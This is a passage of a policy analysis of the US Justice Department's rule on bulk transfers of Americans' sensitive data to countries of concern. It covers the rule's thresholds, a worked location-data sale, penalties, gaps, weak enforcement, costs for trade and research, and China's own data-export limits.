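Lee Licata, who helped run the Justice Department's Data Security Program, goes further in *Closing the Front Door* (2026) and describes Iranian intelligence following American troops "for pennies". In its published answer, Central Command did not name the adversary or the seller, or say whether any attack relied on the data. The answer is good evidence that adversaries exploit such data, but weaker evidence that the data helped them forecast anything.

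Licata describes a 2023 study in which researchers at Duke University posed as international buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 service members for 12 to 32 cents each. Even at 32 cents each, the records would have cost less than $10,000 in total.

### What the rule covers

The rule lists China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as "countries of concern". It also applies to "covered persons", such as companies based in those countries, people who mainly live there, and companies at least half owned by covered persons. A Russian living in Germany is normally not a covered person unless he works for the Russian state or a covered company.

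The rule, *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (eCFR, 2025), sets a threshold for each type of data and applies it to the combined total of all deals between the same two parties over 12 months.

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and fingerprints | 1,000 people |
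| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked personal identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

A dataset that mixes several types of data is subject to the lowest of their thresholds. The thresholds apply even if names are removed or the data is encrypted. This is sensible, since in a 2019 New York Times investigation that Licata cites, reporters used supposedly anonymous data to follow a Secret Service agent and work out where the president had been.

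The rule has no threshold for location data from sensitive government sites on a published list, or for any sensitive personal data that the seller markets as being about current or recent government employees, including soldiers. It would therefore bar an American broker from selling Duke's military records to a Chinese company, even if they covered only a few people.

American companies may not sell or license data above the thresholds to a country of concern or a covered person. They may still hire a covered person, use one as a supplier or accept one as an investor, if they follow federal security requirements. The rule forbids even those arrangements when they involve bulk genomes or similar biological data.

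The rule also covers some AI products. In one of its examples, the American subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on Americans' health records, and the chatbot can reproduce the records when asked. If the subsidiary knows or should know this, it may not sell the parent company a subscription to it.

The rule exempts much ordinary business, including payments, online purchases, international phone roaming, company payrolls, and the data regulators need to approve a drug. It also exempts the US government's official business.

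### A sample sale of location data

Suppose an American broker wants to sell a month of location records from 5,000 Americans' phones, accurate to 20 metres, to an advertising company in Shanghai. The rule prohibits the sale because records this accurate count as precise location data, they come from more than 1,000 phones, the buyer is a covered person, and no exemption applies.

Small changes to the sale can alter the answer:

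| Change | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| The records cover 800 phones | Allowed, unless some records come from a listed site or other sales to the buyer that year take the total above 1,000 |
| The 800 phones are advertised as soldiers' phones | Banned |
| The Shanghai company stores the 5,000 phones' records for the broker | Allowed with the required security measures |
| The buyer is an independent German company | Allowed if the contract forbids resale to covered persons and countries of concern |
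| The buyer is the Shanghai company's American subsidiary | Usually allowed, but the subsidiary may not sell or license the records to its parent |

The German sale depends on a promise that the broker may find hard to check. The broker must report any known or suspected breach of that promise within 14 days. A sale that the rule allows may still break a separate law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024. That law sets no minimum number of people, but it covers only data brokers and four of the rule's six countries.

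The maximum civil penalty is $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. If the broker charged the Shanghai company 32 cents a phone, the broker would earn $1,600. The sale would lose money on average if the chance of a single maximum penalty were above 1,600/368,136, or about 0.4%. For a $10 million sale, the maximum is $20 million, so the chance would have to exceed 50%. Deliberate violations can also lead to a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, which may deter an executive more than the civil penalty.

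### What the rule does not reach

The rule does not prevent theft of the data. It also excludes information lawfully available to the public, so it would not stop a company like Zhenhua from copying public profiles. American agencies may keep collecting and buying data. According to the letter to the Pentagon, the department's purchases have encouraged the growth of the industry that now endangers its personnel.

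The rule also adds up sales only between the same two parties, so it can miss purchases for a central forecasting system, which joins data from many sellers. If 30 brokers each sell a Chinese company records from a different 900 phones, the buyer gets records from 27,000 phones and no broker crosses the threshold. Structuring a sale to evade the rule is illegal, but a broker who does not know about the other 29 has probably not broken it. These sales might still break the 2024 law.

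The same problem arises with identifiers. If a broker sells a list of devices that used the wi-fi at a restaurant inside a certain government building, the rule treats the list as sensitive because its description links the devices to a place. But a list of device numbers alone is not treated as sensitive, even if the buyer can get the matching names from an unrelated seller.

The rule also leaves a gap for foreign suppliers. An American DNA-testing company may store its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud company that is not a covered person. The cloud company may then hire people in China to manage the database, provided the American company did not arrange this to evade the rule.

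The rule protects data about individuals and explicitly excludes trade secrets and other data that do not relate to a person. A rival forecasting an American company's next product would care more about the company's orders, suppliers and unreleased code. Other laws protect some of that information. Even where the rule denies a rival some data, its forecasts may suffer little if prices and news already reveal most of what matters.

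The Pentagon could close some of these gaps by reducing the data its phones share. The letter asks it to disable the advertising ID on all government phones and require personnel to do the same on phones they take on deployment. This would make it harder for buyers in any country to assemble tracks. But Central Command's guidance warns that switching off location features does not always disable them completely.

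### Enforcement so far

The Justice Department generally paused civil enforcement until July 2025, except for "egregious, willful violations", Mondaq reported. The last requirements, on audits and reports, took effect that October.

Licata wrote in August 2026 that the program had "largely remained inert" since the department published its guidance in April 2025. The department had not yet brought a civil case under it. The department had estimated that the program needed about $15 million a year, but the administration's 2027 budget request included nothing for it. By comparison, Congress has authorized $150 million a year for the Treasury's program on American investment abroad. Licata helped build the data program and is obviously sympathetic to it, but others can check the lack of funding and cases.

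In disclosures to California for 2025, 33 data brokers said they had sold data to, or shared it with, governments or companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which the rule targets. This does not prove that all 33 broke the rule, because some of the data may have been below the thresholds and some sales may have happened before April 2025. But the disclosures would give investigators an easy place to start.

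The FTC has been somewhat more active under the 2024 law. Hickey (2026) reports in *Cross-Border Transfers Of American Personal Information Carry Heightened Regulatory, Litigation Risks* that the FTC sent warning letters in February 2026 to 13 data brokers that had offered information about whether people were in the armed forces. In the letters, the FTC did not accuse the brokers of breaking the law.

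The Justice Department's rule gives individuals no right to sue, so private lawyers are trying to use it in cases brought under wiretapping and privacy laws. They argue that a user's consent to data sharing is invalid if the sharing violates the rule. National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule* explains that these laws can bring damages of $10,000 or more per violation for each person. With millions of users, a successful case could cost a company far more than the Justice Department's civil penalty. Companies would then have a reason to obey the rule even if the department did little to enforce it, but they might also stop lawful sharing for fear of a lawsuit.

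### Costs for trade and research

The rule covers much more than data brokers. The law firm White & Case (2026) warns that it affects routine hiring, suppliers and investment in many industries. Licata acknowledges that companies are spending a lot to trace where their data goes and who can see it.

Foreign retailers also lose a way to find customers. National Law Review's *Data Left on the Cutting Room Floor* describes how overseas fashion companies buy American consumer data to plan their stock and marketing. Under the rule, a Chinese clothing company can still receive an American customer's address to deliver a coat, but it cannot buy the purchase histories of more than 10,000 Americans from a broker to decide which coats to make. The company's purpose might be innocent, but the broker has no reliable way to tell.

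Whether the rule lets researchers share data can depend on who pays. An American and a Chinese scientist may exchange Americans' genomes while writing a paper together, if no money or other benefit changes hands. The rule forbids the same exchange if a Chinese university requires it as a condition of a grant to the American. An American hospital normally cannot pay a Chinese laboratory to analyse more than 100 patients' genomes, but it may do so as part of research under a federal grant.

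These distinctions are hard to justify by the danger of the data alone, since a genome contains the same information whoever paid for the study. A defender could answer that a federal agency can attach its own security conditions to a grant. The government tightened some of these conditions in April 2025, when the National Institutes of Health barred institutions in the six countries from its restricted databases of genetic and health data.

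Supporters answer the complaints about trade by saying that the buyer's interest directly conflicts with the country's security. Licata argues that privacy laws based on individual consent cannot solve the problem, because an adversary can learn about a whole military unit even if some of its members opt out. He also thinks that much of the burden on honest companies comes from poor administration. The department can license deals the rule would otherwise forbid and advise companies on whether a deal is legal, but companies are still waiting for these answers. He recommends starting with genomes, where there are few companies to regulate, then moving on to data brokers.

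That seems a reasonable order if money is short, though location data are the more immediate danger to troops. Licata also wants Congress to write the program into law, because it rests on an executive order that a president can revoke.

The rule is still of some use despite its gaps. Buying data is cheap and hard to notice, while breaking into a telephone company takes skill and risks discovery. A rival that has to steal data it used to buy will probably get less of it. But this benefit depends on brokers expecting enforcement.

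### China's limits on data exports

China also restricts data leaving the country, and its rules apply to every destination. Under rules eased in March 2024, a company generally needs a government security assessment before it sends the personal data of a million people, or the sensitive personal data of 10,000, abroad in a year. Smaller exports may need an approved contract or a certificate. Like the American rule, China's rules have exemptions for things like online shopping.

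China also requires an assessment for "important data", which the government defines as data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. These can include maps and industrial records with no personal information, so China's rules protect some of the company data that the American rule leaves out. The definition is vague, so companies may withhold harmless data to be safe. A separate provision bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

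These rules seem to have made China harder to observe. In late 2021, as a new privacy law took effect, Chinese companies stopped passing on many of the radio signals that ships send to report their positions. According to the shipping data company VesselsValue, signals available from Chinese waters fell by about 90% within a few weeks. Analysts abroad use these signals to track trade and port delays. They could still follow ships by satellite, but less precisely near crowded harbours.
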